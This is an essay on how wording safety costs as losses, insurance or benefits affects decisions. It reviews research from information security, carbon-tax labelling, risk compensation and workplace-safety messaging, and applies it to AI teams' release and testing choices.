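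Information security professionals do work that resembles AI safety, because they decide how much to spend on preventing harm that may never happen. In *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues studied 78 people, most of them working in the field. The participants said how much they would pay to halve the probability of a loss, to halve its size, or to avoid the risk altogether. They knew their payment for taking part would depend on one of their choices, but not which one.

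They would pay about $8.60 on average to avoid a 5% chance of losing $50, more than three times the expected loss of $2.50, but only about $13 to avoid a 50% chance of the same loss, roughly half the expected loss of $25. Prospect theory predicts this pattern, and it supports the idea that people will pay for protection against rare failures when they know the odds.

The professionals would pay about as much to halve the 5% risk as to eliminate it. This is surprising because Tversky and Kahneman had argued that people find protection especially attractive when it removes a danger completely. Mersinas and colleagues suggest that security professionals may see reducing risk as their job, or may doubt that anyone can eliminate it. Engineers who test AI models could well share that doubt.

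To study framing, Mersinas and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. The first received $30 and faced possible losses over a series of lotteries, while the second started with nothing and faced possible gains. The second group would pay significantly more than the first to remove the risk entirely, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they would pay to halve it. With only 25 to 28 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that wording alone can promote safety tests, since most tests reduce a risk without removing it.

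The third group also faced losses but received a fresh $10 before each set of lotteries instead of $30 at the start. They were willing to pay more to remove the risk than the group that received $30 at the start. Giving every release its own testing budget might therefore encourage more spending on safety than a shared annual budget of the same total. Testing this would require an experiment inside a company, because people's choices with $10 are a poor guide to how managers handle millions of dollars.

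### How ML researchers respond to wording

ML researchers' forecasts can change a lot depending on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some named the year by which this would have a given probability, while others gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. AI has advanced so fast since then that the forecasts are out of date, but the gap between them shows that expertise in machine learning did not make the answers consistent.

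The same survey produced an even larger gap between tasks and occupations. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in an earlier survey, with forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. The two questions differed in more than wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before forecasting full automation, which may have made it seem further away.

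Wording also affected estimates of danger. Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause apparently made the danger easier to believe. Explaining in a memo how a model might fail could have a similar effect on colleagues who would otherwise ignore a rare failure.

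Other changes made no difference. About half of the researchers who answered a question about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, finding and reducing bias in AI models. They were no more likely than the rest to say that society should give such research a higher priority. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys still lists inconsistent answers to differently worded questions among the surveys' most serious limitations, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of expert surveys in general.

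Two surveys happened to define safety research in different ways. In 2016, researchers read a definition about minimizing the risks of AI systems, and 47% said the work deserved a higher priority. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), the definition was about making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions, and 68% said the same.

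Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, three years after the earlier one, so the difference may reflect a change in opinion rather than the more positive definition. In 2023 Grace and colleagues returned to essentially the older definition and got 70%. The simplest explanation is that researchers had become more concerned about safety, though the wording may still have had a small effect. Neither definition mentioned what safety research would cost, so even a randomized comparison of the two would not have tested the effect of presenting safety as a cost.

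### An experiment on a safety decision

None of these studies asked ML practitioners to accept or reject a safety measure after reading about either its cost or its benefit. Apart from the disease problem, the scenarios were mostly about deadlines and money, and the decisions did not endanger anyone else. Participants also chose alone. In a real team, a colleague might point out that securing $18 million means giving up $2 million, which might reduce the effect of the wording.

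A survey experiment could recruit people who have worked on training, testing or releasing a model, and have each read one of three versions of the release memo. The cost version would describe the outcomes of testing and of shipping now as losses from the expected $20 million, the upside version would describe them as earnings, and the third would give both the loss and the earnings for each option.

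The participant would then decide whether to test or ship. The third version would show what people choose when the memo includes the result of the subtraction. Researchers could then see which of the other two versions moves people further from that choice. They could also tell half the participants that a computer had picked the wording at random. If the effect disappeared in that half, readers had probably been treating the wording as a clue to what the writer believed.

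The experiment should also vary the odds. In a second set of memos, the chance of a serious fault would be 50%, and the price of testing would rise to $10 million so that both options still earned the same on average. Prospect theory predicts that the wording will affect choices in this set but not when the chance of a fault is 10%.

If the effect were as large as the one among the programming students, about 290 people per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether an effect of that size at a 50% chance disappears at a 10% chance would take about 2,300 people for the cost and upside versions alone. That is a lot, but Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses after inviting about 20,000 researchers and, according to AI Impacts, offering them $50 each. Far fewer people decide on releases than publish research, so a study of that group would be smaller and could reliably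 detect only larger effects.

A second experiment could give the choice real consequences. ML engineers would spend a paid afternoon preparing a small model for release, with a $100 bonus at the end. They could run a safety check that reduced the bonus to $90. If they skipped it, there would be a one-in-ten chance that a fault cancelled both the bonus and a $100 donation to a hospital charity. Engineers would read either that the check "costs $10 of your bonus" or that it "secures $90 of your bonus", and the researchers would count how many ran it. Some engineers would work alone and others in teams of three, where one member would read the instructions and recommend a choice to the other two.

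## Renaming a safety cost as a benefit

Giving a charge a more attractive name can change people's choices a lot, but mainly among those who disliked the old name. In experiments with carbon charges, a new label strongly affected Republicans' choices but had little effect on Democrats'. Many people who refuse a sure loss will pay the same sum when it is called an insurance premium, so the new name doesn't have to suggest a profit. Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices by consumers. Presenting safety as a way to move faster may also lead people to use the protection to take more risks.

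### Why security is hard to sell

For decades, computer security companies have tried presenting their products as a benefit. In *How to Sell Security*, an article for technology executives, Schneier (2008) argues that this doesn't work. A buyer has to choose between a small certain loss, the price of the product, and a large uncertain one, the damage from an attack. People tend to gamble when every option is a loss, so they risk the attack. A technology chief who asks senior managers for a security budget has the same problem.

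Vendors respond with slogans about letting customers focus on their business and with return-on-investment models that show how profitable the purchase will be. Schneier, an experienced practitioner, writes that these "never seem to work", but gives no sales figures to support this impression. A shorter version, *How the Human Brain Buys Security*, adds that greed is much easier to sell than fear.

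Schneier's psychological argument relies on an experiment in which about 70% of people preferred a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500, but few companies face a 50% chance of a disastrous attack. Prospect theory predicts that people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a rare loss. The table below applies the theory's 1992 formula to a product that eliminates the risk of a $1 million attack.

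| Chance of an attack | Average loss | Highest price the formula predicts people will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $83,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $134,000 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $248,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $408,000 |

Prospect theory predicts that people will buy a security product priced at the average loss when the chance of an attack is below about one in four, and refuse it when the chance is higher. Consistent with this, the security professionals studied by Mersinas and colleagues paid more than the average loss to avoid a 5% risk. Prospect theory alone therefore can't explain why security is hard to sell.

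Buyers may ignore the risk. Schneier mentions that people buy burglar alarms only after a burglar has robbed them or a neighbour. A robbery next door makes burglary seem possible without turning the price of an alarm into a gain.

Buyers may also dislike protection that removes only part of a risk, as people did with the vaccine that worked in half of all cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) imagine earthquake insurance that costs half the usual premium but pays only if the earthquake strikes on an odd day of the month. Most people find this unattractive, even though it covers more than half of all days.

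Schneier thinks scaring buyers works but is "not very ethical". He recommends building security into products people already want, as carmakers do with safety features. Inside a company, this means including security in every project's budget. An AI team could do the same by putting safety tests in the first draft of its schedule.

Kahneman and Tversky's work on mental accounting, the way people group gains and losses, suggests why renaming a safety cost as a benefit might help. They asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to another shop to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said yes, compared with 29% when it cost $125. People judged the $5 saving against the calculator's price. Two weeks of tests may likewise seem short as part of a nine-month project and long as a separate item at the end. Kahneman and Tversky also note that shopkeepers don't feel each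 payment to a supplier as a loss, because they balance costs against revenues over a period.

But somebody has to want the tests enough to schedule them. Financial Cryptography's *Selling Security using Prospect Theory. Or not* (2008), a reply to Schneier, objects that general suppliers don't provide security if their customers don't value it. It gives Microsoft in the 1980s and 1990s as an example. A reader commented that carmakers may have built in safety features only because governments required them. An AI company can impose a similar requirement on itself by making safeguards a condition of release.

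### Losses, costs and insurance premiums

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish losses from costs. People mind a cost less than a loss because they get something in return. They cite a study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which 80% of participants preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. When the $50 was the price of insurance against the same risk, only 35% refused to pay it.

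The label reversed the majority's choice without changing any amounts. It may have had such a large effect because the options were otherwise close. At a 25% chance of loss, the gamble and the sure loss are almost equally bad under the 1992 formula, so even a small influence could change which one people choose.

Other researchers have found similar effects. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980), in *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses*, reported that people were more cautious when a choice was presented as insurance than when it was presented as a mathematically identical gamble. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that describing premiums and benefits differently changed people's hypothetical insurance purchases. They also gave examples from insurance markets that suggest the same happens with real money,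 though examples are weaker evidence than an experiment.

The distinction also affects choices about gambles that people might win. Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 students whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100. In both cases, a winner ends up $95 ahead and a loser $5 behind, but 55 students answered the two questions differently. Of those, 42 turned down the gamble but said they would buy the ticket.

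These results suggest that the word "cost" may do less damage in the release memo than the missing purchase. "Two more weeks of safety tests will cost us $2 million" gives a price without saying what the money buys. The writer could put it this way instead:

> For $2 million, we can insure this release against a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million.

This sentence still states the cost, and it uses only facts the team already has. It might persuade more people than "secure $18 million", but the insurance experiments didn't test this, since they compared a premium with a bare loss, not with a gain. The word "insure" would also be misleading if the tests caught only some of the serious faults.

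A label can also suggest which price is normal. Kahneman and Tversky cite the economist Richard Thaler's example of shops that charge more for paying by credit card. Card industry lobbyists insisted that shops call the difference a cash discount, not a card surcharge, because customers mind missing a discount less than paying extra.

A team lead could likewise change "the release takes eight weeks, and the tests would add two" to "the release takes ten weeks, and skipping the tests would save two", as long as nobody has promised a customer the eight-week date.

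### A carbon tax or a carbon offset

In 2010 psychologists at Columbia University published three experiments on renaming a charge. In the first, 245 Americans chose between cheaper and more expensive versions of the same fuel, flight, electricity and computer. The more expensive version included a charge to pay for reducing carbon dioxide, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $352 instead of $345. Some participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and others read that it was a carbon offset.

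| Chose the dearer product | Offset | Tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats** | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| **Independents** | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| **Republicans** | 53% | 13% | 40 points |

The three groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to pay when the charge was called an offset, but Republicans were much less willing to pay it when it was called a tax. The label had a similar but smaller effect on whether people thought the charge should be compulsory.

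The two versions of this experiment also differed in one sentence of explanation. People in the tax version read that the price should reflect the true cost to society, while people in the offset version read that the activity would become carbon neutral. The psychologists therefore ran a second experiment with 337 people in which they changed only the word "tax" or "offset" and offered only the flight. Among Republicans, 58% chose the more expensive ticket with an offset and 26% chose it with a tax. The corresponding figures were 63% and 37% for independents, and 64% and 62% for Democrats.

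The participants didn't have to buy anything, and the psychologists acknowledge that people may have overstated what they would pay because they wanted to look or feel good. They expect fewer people to choose the more expensive product in real life, but think the label would still make a difference.

They explain the results with query theory, which holds that people compare options by asking themselves a series of questions. A traveller might ask "Why should I buy the more expensive ticket?" and then "Why should I buy the cheaper one?" The first question usually brings more reasons to mind, because retrieving one set of reasons makes it harder to retrieve the other. People start with the option that sounds more attractive, so a label can change the balance of reasons by changing the order of the questions. A Republican who reads "tax" may think about the extra $7 first and then think of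 fewer climate-related reasons to pay it.

To test this, the psychologists asked people in the second experiment to type their thoughts one at a time before choosing a ticket. Participants later marked which ticket each thought supported. The psychologists then calculated a score for the order of the thoughts:

> order score = 2 × (C − D) / n

Here C is the median position of thoughts in favour of the cheaper ticket, D is the median position of thoughts in favour of the more expensive one, and n is the total number of thoughts. If a traveller lists two reasons for the more expensive ticket and then two for the cheaper one, D is 1.5, C is 3.5, and the score is 1. The opposite order gives a score of −1.

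With the tax label, scores were highest among Democrats, lower among independents and lowest among Republicans, but the trend was not significant with the offset label. The order of people's thoughts and the balance between the two sides together accounted for about half of the variation in their choices. Mood did not seem to be responsible, because the label did not significantly affect how positive or negative people said they felt.

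Participants might still have decided at once and then typed reasons to justify their choice. To test this, the psychologists told 316 people in the third experiment which ticket to think about first. When people listed their thoughts in the order that is natural according to the theory, Republicans were again less willing to choose the taxed ticket. The difference disappeared when people used the opposite order.

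This is evidence that the order of thoughts affects choices, but the exclusions in the main analysis weaken it. The analysis left out people who did not follow instructions, and only 46% of the Republicans told to start with reasons for the taxed ticket did so. The Republicans who remained may have disliked taxes less to begin with than those it left out.

### What this implies for "alignment tax"

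The carbon experiments don't show that the phrase "alignment tax" discourages ML practitioners from doing safety work. The word "tax" made little difference to Democrats, and it might make little difference to engineers who read it as jargon for overhead. If the phrase does discourage anyone, it's probably people who dislike taxes or already see the safety team as imposing a burden on them.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 30 out of 100 engineers react to the word "tax" as Republicans did in the second experiment, and the other 70 as Democrats did. Replacing the word would win over about 10 of the 30 and one of the 70. If all 100 reacted like the Democrats, it would win over two. A company would need to know its engineers' attitudes to judge whether a new name was worth the trouble. "Alignment tax" is also useful because it names something researchers try to measure and reduce, and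 a more flattering name could make that harder to discuss.

Describing safety work as a benefit may put off people who didn't mind it being described as a cost. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of social media messages in which liberals were less willing to share a cause they agreed with when the message appealed to values associated with conservatives. Conservatives shared messages regardless of the moral wording. Similarly, engineers who care about safety because they want to protect people might dislike hearing it described as a competitive advantage.

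If query theory is right, a team lead could also keep the name and change the order of discussion. Before a release meeting, everyone could write down reasons for running the tests and then reasons against. This would add no new claims, and everyone could see what the team lead was doing. It might fail with the people who most dislike the tests, since many Republicans found it hard to list reasons for paying a tax first.

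### Business arguments and moral arguments

People who present safety as a benefit usually mean a benefit to the business. Employees can also argue that safety work is the right thing to do, and research on other social issues suggests that managers sometimes find this more persuasive than a business argument. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three field surveys and one experiment on how employees persuade managers to act on such issues, and concludes that moral language works best when employees connect it to the organisation's own values or mission.

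One survey asked 141 working adults about times when they had raised a social issue with management. According to Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause*, the issues included local charity, disaster relief and inequality at work. In another survey, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the employees reported which arguments they had used, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and how the organisation had responded.

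In both surveys, moral arguments were most effective when they fitted the organisation's mission. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports that economic arguments and moral arguments unrelated to the mission were less effective. For example, Rice Business says that managers at a water utility are more likely to support a campaign for clean drinking water than managers at a paper mill are.

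In the experiment, however, arguments about economic benefits were more persuasive than moral ones, according to Michigan Ross. The 170 adults who took part imagined being supervisors at a manufacturing company while an employee proposed a green technology. Mayer suggests that they may have answered as they thought a manager should, with the bottom line in mind.

That is plausible, but the surveys also have a problem, because employees chose their own arguments and may have used moral language mostly with managers who already shared their values. The evidence therefore doesn't justify replacing every business case for AI safety with a moral one, but it does suggest that a business case isn't always the best choice, especially at a company that says safety is part of its mission. Whoever writes the release memo at such a company might say, "We have promised hospitals a model they can trust,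 so we owe them these tests."

Moral arguments that work may also rely on negative feelings. Mayer and colleagues found that they worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, and found no support for the idea that they worked by inspiring managers to help others. The sentence about hospitals would then work much like a loss-framed message, by persuading managers who imagine how guilty they would feel if they broke the promise.

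### Using up the extra safety

Advocates of safety work sometimes promise that it will let a team release models sooner or more often. If the team believes them, it may take more risks. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, Hedlund described risk compensation, the theory that people "use up" the safety a protective measure gives them by acting less carefully.

Suppose a company releases four models a year, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault. It can expect 0.4 serious faults a year. New tests reduce the chance to 4%, which encourages the company to release a model every month, and it can now expect 0.48 serious faults a year. Each release is safer, but the company causes slightly more harm overall. It might still consider the extra models worthwhile, but its users would bear much of the risk.

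The best-known field evidence comes from a study of Munich taxi drivers, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

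Evans points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups of taxis had about the same number of crashes. But the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. Studies of other drivers gave mixed results. In Canadian insurance data, cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost barely changed.

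If accidents fall less than expected after a safety improvement, that doesn't prove risk compensation, because crashes can also change without drivers becoming careless. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared seven of the company's models before and after anti-lock brakes became standard. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped sooner than the driver behind expected.

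Direct observation of drivers gives the theory little support. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio with a laser and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting their behaviour to the brakes. The laser couldn't detect inattention, though, which was one of the changes the Munich researchers reported.

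Mazzae and colleagues also mention a closed-course study that is more relevant to how people present safety. Drivers who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised using them drove faster and braked later than a control group with ordinary brakes. The control group received no explanation, so we can't separate the effect of hearing about the benefits from the effect of having better brakes. But people have to know about a protection before they can take advantage of it by taking more risks, and in a telephone survey many American drivers didn't know whether their cars had anti-lock brakes. Engineers who constantly hear about the benefits of their safety tests could be more like the informed drivers on the closed course than the drivers in the survey.

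Risk compensation also appeared in a simulation of construction work, described in *Because It Can Help Us Maintain Safer Workplaces* by De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh. Workers laid shingles on a real sloping roof while virtual reality made them feel 20 feet above the ground. When the researchers added guardrails and a system to stop falls, the workers stepped closer to the edge and leaned over it more. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%. Even if the workers realized they couldn't really fall 20 feet, that doesn't explain the increase, because they would have known it at every level of protection.

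Research on helmets is less consistent. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which wearing a helmet had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with helmets but women did not. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* found that motorcyclists in Taiwan who didn't wear helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed. This suggests that careful habits tend to go together, but it can't show how wearing a helmet changes a rider's behaviour.

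One safe habit can also lead to others. De la Garza and colleagues describe a study of pizza delivery drivers at two stores. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections, while managers at the other store imposed the same goal. Both groups met the goal, but only the drivers who had helped set it began using their turn signals and seat belts more.

De la Garza and colleagues think that having a choice caused the difference. If they are right, an AI team that sets its own testing goal might become more careful in other parts of its work, while a team with an imposed goal might do only what the goal requires. The pizza study is weak evidence for this because it had only one store of each kind, and the two may have differed in other ways.

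## What safety messages do to workers and firms

A safety message can change what employers do, but it seems to matter little whether the message is about benefits or harm. In a trial with 97,182 American worksites, brochures nearly doubled requests for free safety advice, and a brochure about the financial benefits of safety did about as well as one designed to frighten employers. In Chile, small firms had fewer accidents after their managers received pamphlets to share with workers. Emails to managers about what accidents cost them had no detectable effect when used alone.

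The studies below mostly compared messages about the gains from taking a safety measure with messages about the losses from not taking it, so they are better evidence about how to argue for the measure than about how to describe its cost.

### Prevention and detection

In the 1990s, health psychologists proposed that gain-framed messages work better for prevention and loss-framed messages work better for detection. Putting on sunscreen feels safe, but going for a cancer screening feels riskier because the doctor may find a tumour. If people take more risks when they think about losses, as prospect theory predicts, a message about harms should work better for screening and a message about benefits should work better for sunscreen.

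In AI development, a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon is prevention. A test of whether the model could give such help is detection, and a team about to launch may dread the result as a patient dreads a scan. If the hypothesis held for engineers, a team lead could argue for the filter by writing "With this filter, we protect the public" and for the test by writing "Without this test, we may release a model that helps someone build a weapon".

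Skipping an AI safety test is only loosely analogous to skipping a medical screening, because the patient is the one who suffers from a missed tumour, while an untested model may harm a stranger without the team ever learning of it.

In a 2013 conference presentation, *Encouraging Prevention and Detection Safety Behaviors*, Britton and Jex give a different reason for the same prediction. They suggest that people take preventive steps eagerly and with a sense of accomplishment, but go for checks out of vigilance and duty. A message should persuade best when it matches that motive. If they are right, engineers who enjoy finding flaws in a model might respond better to a message about the benefits of testing, even though testing is a form of detection.

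### Small differences in health studies

Researchers have pooled the health experiments several times, and most of the differences they found between messages are close to zero. They often report these differences as correlations, which are easier to judge when converted to percentages. If half the readers take a precaution, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who read the better message take it, compared with 45% of those who read the other.

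Across 93 studies of disease prevention with 21,656 participants, gain-framed messages had an advantage of 0.03, or about 51.5% against 48.5%. *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009) pooled 53 studies of disease detection with 9,145 participants and found that loss-framed messages had an advantage of 0.04. Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but few team leads would notice effects this small.

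The advantage of gain-framed messages in prevention seems to come from dental hygiene, and prospect theory may explain why. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* points out that people may think cavities are likely if they neglect their teeth. Wording should matter more for likely harms than for rare ones. This explanation is speculative, because advice about brushing doesn't usually state the odds or offer a gamble. If it is right, gain-framed messages would help most with faults that engineers already expect.

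*Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Gallagher and Updegraff, 2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, found that gain-framed messages led to more preventive behaviour than loss-framed ones. The correlation was 0.083, roughly equivalent to 54% of people acting after a gain-framed message against 46% after a loss-framed one. The two kinds of message did not differ in their effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour meant to detect illness. The advantage in prevention was about twice as large immediately after people read the message as it was later, but this difference was statistically significant only under the less cautious of two methods.

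Gallagher and Updegraff found an advantage for gain-framed messages about skin cancer prevention, but O'Keefe and Wu (2012), in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, pooled 33 studies and found none. Gallagher and Updegraff also found no effect of framing on detection, whereas *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* found an advantage for loss-framed messages about cancer screening.

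Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007), who support the hypothesis, replied to the analysis of 93 prevention studies in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*. They argued that newer approaches could make framed messages more effective. Recent reviews offer the hypothesis only modest support. A 2026 meta-analysis, *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, found no significant difference between gain- and loss-framed messages in how much inactive adults exercised or intended to exercise, but gain-framed messages led to more exercise in one subgroup, people from the general population. *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, a review of 19 studies, found no clear effect on attitudes or intentions and, if anything, a weak advantage for loss-framed messages.

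A message can work even when its framing makes no difference. *Behavioral interventions for vaccination uptake* describes a trial in India in which health educators visited mothers to explain the tetanus vaccine. They told some that a vaccinated child was more likely to stay healthy, and others that an unvaccinated child was more likely to fall ill. Children in these two groups were 1.7 times as likely to be fully immunized as children in a control group, and immunization rates did not differ between the two groups.

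### Hearing protection at work

The best-known workplace experiment seems at first to favour positive messages. In *Using persuasive messages to encourage voluntary hearing protection among coal miners* (2005), Stephenson, Witte and colleagues randomly assigned 23 mines in West Virginia and Pennsylvania to receive positive, negative, neutral or no messages. They picked 50 miners from each mine, mailed those in the message groups two postcards a week apart, and had safety representatives put up matching posters. A week after the second postcard, they asked the miners how often they wore hearing protection, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (all of the time), and whether they felt manipulated into wearing it.

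| Postcards | Wore protection, first survey | Wore protection, about five weeks later | Felt manipulated, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 5.22 | 5.30 | 1.92 |
| **Neutral** | 5.04 | 5.34 | 2.70 |
| **Negative** | 4.29 | 4.62 | 2.78 |
| **None** | 4.48 | 4.73 | 2.85 |

The neutral postcards did about as well as the positive ones, and the negative ones did no better than sending nothing. A later paper on the same campaign, *Conversations among coal miners* (2009), concluded that neutral messages had the most influence and negative messages the least. If engineers respond the same way, a safety lead can tell them what to do without having to make it sound cheerful.

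Stephenson and colleagues varied mood more than gains and losses. They had 36 miners rate 33 draft messages by how happy, glad, anxious, scared or upset each one made them feel, and chose the final six from those ratings. Every postcard, including the positive ones, had the same text on the back, which included a warning that up to 90% of miners suffer significant hearing loss during their careers.

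The results are also less certain than the table suggests. Only 28% of the miners answered the first survey, and those who did may have cared more about their hearing than the rest. The researchers attached both postcards to the questionnaire, so miners saw the message again just before they reported their behaviour. Before the campaign, nobody had asked the miners how often they wore hearing protection, so some of the differences may already have existed.

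Randomizing whole mines makes this last problem worse, because miners at one site share the same noise, equipment and supervisors. Each kind of postcard went to only six mines, so two or three unusually careful mines could have raised a group's average. Stephenson and colleagues analysed the 324 replies as if each miner had been assigned separately. If a tenth of the variation in the answers came from differences between mines, those replies would contain about as much information as 140 independent ones.

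Britton and Jex came closer to comparing messages about gains with messages about losses. They recruited 408 workers in production, construction, mining and other trades for an online experiment that was also about hearing. Some workers read messages about prevention, which meant wearing hearing protection and installing a noise muffler. Others read about detection, which meant measuring noise levels and having a hearing test. Within each topic, workers read about the benefits of taking these steps, the harms of skipping them, or only that the steps were important.

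The framing made no significant difference for prevention. For detection, workers who read about benefits expressed stronger intentions than those who read about harms (average ratings of 4.16 and 3.90), the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The difference is small, only about 200 workers read about detection, and nobody checked whether they later measured any noise or had their hearing tested.

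Britton and Jex suggest that the messages may have been too wordy, or that workers may see every safety step as a way to achieve something good. They also wonder whether detection at work is like detection in medicine. A noise reading can reveal a fault in a machine, while a mammogram can reveal a disease in one's own body. Tests on an AI model are more like the noise reading, though the engineers built the model and may take its faults personally.

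### Brochures for American employers

Trials with firms are more informative because they show what employers did. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) funds free, confidential visits by consultants who look for hazards at smaller worksites. The consultants don't issue fines, but the employer must correct any serious hazard they find. Requesting a visit is much like inviting outside experts to test an AI model before release, because both can reveal problems that cost money to fix.

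Juras, Minzner and colleagues, in *The Effect of Marketing on Demand for OSHA’s On-site Consultation Program*, tested whether different brochures would persuade more employers to request a visit. They randomly chose 30,852 worksites in high-hazard industries to receive a brochure three times, a month apart, and used another 66,330 as a control group. Some received OSHA's standard brochure. The others received one of three new kinds, which a marketing specialist had based on psychological theories:

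| Brochure | Worksites that requested a visit within six months |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1.05% |
| **OSHA's standard brochure** | 1.96% |
| **Fear of harm, such as a shutdown** | 1.93% |
| **The employer's own autonomy and competence** | 2.02% |
| **"Safety Pays", on financial benefits** | 2.14% |

All the brochures worked, and the differences between them could easily be chance (p = 0.65 for the three new kinds). The fear brochure had the lowest request rate, although the prevention and detection hypothesis predicts that it would do best. "Safety Pays", which presents safety as a benefit, had the highest rate, but it produced only about two more requests per 1,000 worksites than the fear or standard brochures.

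Juras and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the content of the messages "does not matter". A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the true difference between "Safety Pays" and the fear brochure could be anywhere from about three fewer requests per 1,000 worksites to about seven more, an increase of a third. The trial also provides little evidence about clumsy warnings, because OSHA dropped one version of the fear brochure after reviewers disliked it.

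According to Abt Global's *Using Behavioral Insights to Market a Workplace Safety Program*, a summary from the company that ran the trial, the brochures probably worked because of something they all shared, perhaps the basic information or the friendly cover letter from a senior Labor Department official. Many employers may not have known about the visits, since 85% of the extra requests came from worksites with no previous experience of them. But worksites that had requested a visit in the past five years responded even more strongly to each brochure, so the brochures must also have served as reminders.

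This suggests that an AI company should first make sure every team knows which tests are available and how to book them. It shouldn't expect too much from this, because even after three mailings, only about 2 in 100 worksites asked for a visit.

Warnings may work better when the threat is real. OSHA used to send letters warning especially dangerous worksites that they might face an inspection and that their names would appear on a public list. In an earlier study, Juras and colleagues found that these letters raised requests for free visits by about 20% over the following year, though they call this evidence only suggestive. The letters also told employers about these visits, so the increase may not have come from the threat.

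### Fewer accidents in Chile

A field experiment in Chile measured accidents at 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers, all clients of a large occupational safety organisation. Experts from the organisation visited each firm and sent its manager a safety plan. *Barriers to Organizational Performance* (Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical plan as legalistic and 30 to 40 pages long.

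The researchers then randomly assigned some managers to receive one of three emails. One compared the firm's accident record with the average for its sector, another summarized the safety plan as a checklist, and the third put the firm's accidents in monetary terms. Separately, they sent some firms 20 pamphlets for the manager to hand out to workers. The pamphlets described safety as "everybody's work", listed the main risks the expert had found at that firm, and told workers where to get training.

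Firms that received the pamphlets had 15% fewer accidents per worker than the control group, and the difference was still there 15 months later. About one worker in 20 had an accident each year, so this is roughly seven fewer accidents a year for every 1,000 workers. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, the latest version of the research, reports that accidents also became about 10% less severe and that firms sent workers to more safety training.

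Brahm and colleagues found no evidence that any of the emails reduced accidents on its own. The email about money, which gave managers a business case for safety based on their own records, did seem to strengthen the effect of the pamphlets, as did the checklist. A company might therefore do better to use the business case to support a plan its engineers already know about than to rely on it alone.

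The evidence for these combinations is weak. In an earlier analysis, *Is workplace safety everybody's business?*, Brahm, Lafortune and Tessada (2018) reported that the pamphlets worked especially well alongside the checklist. They also found that comparing firms with their sector reduced accidents for about six months at firms with worse-than-average records. The 2024 analysis found no reliable effect of the comparison, and the latest version pools the three emails because there were too few firms to study each combination separately.

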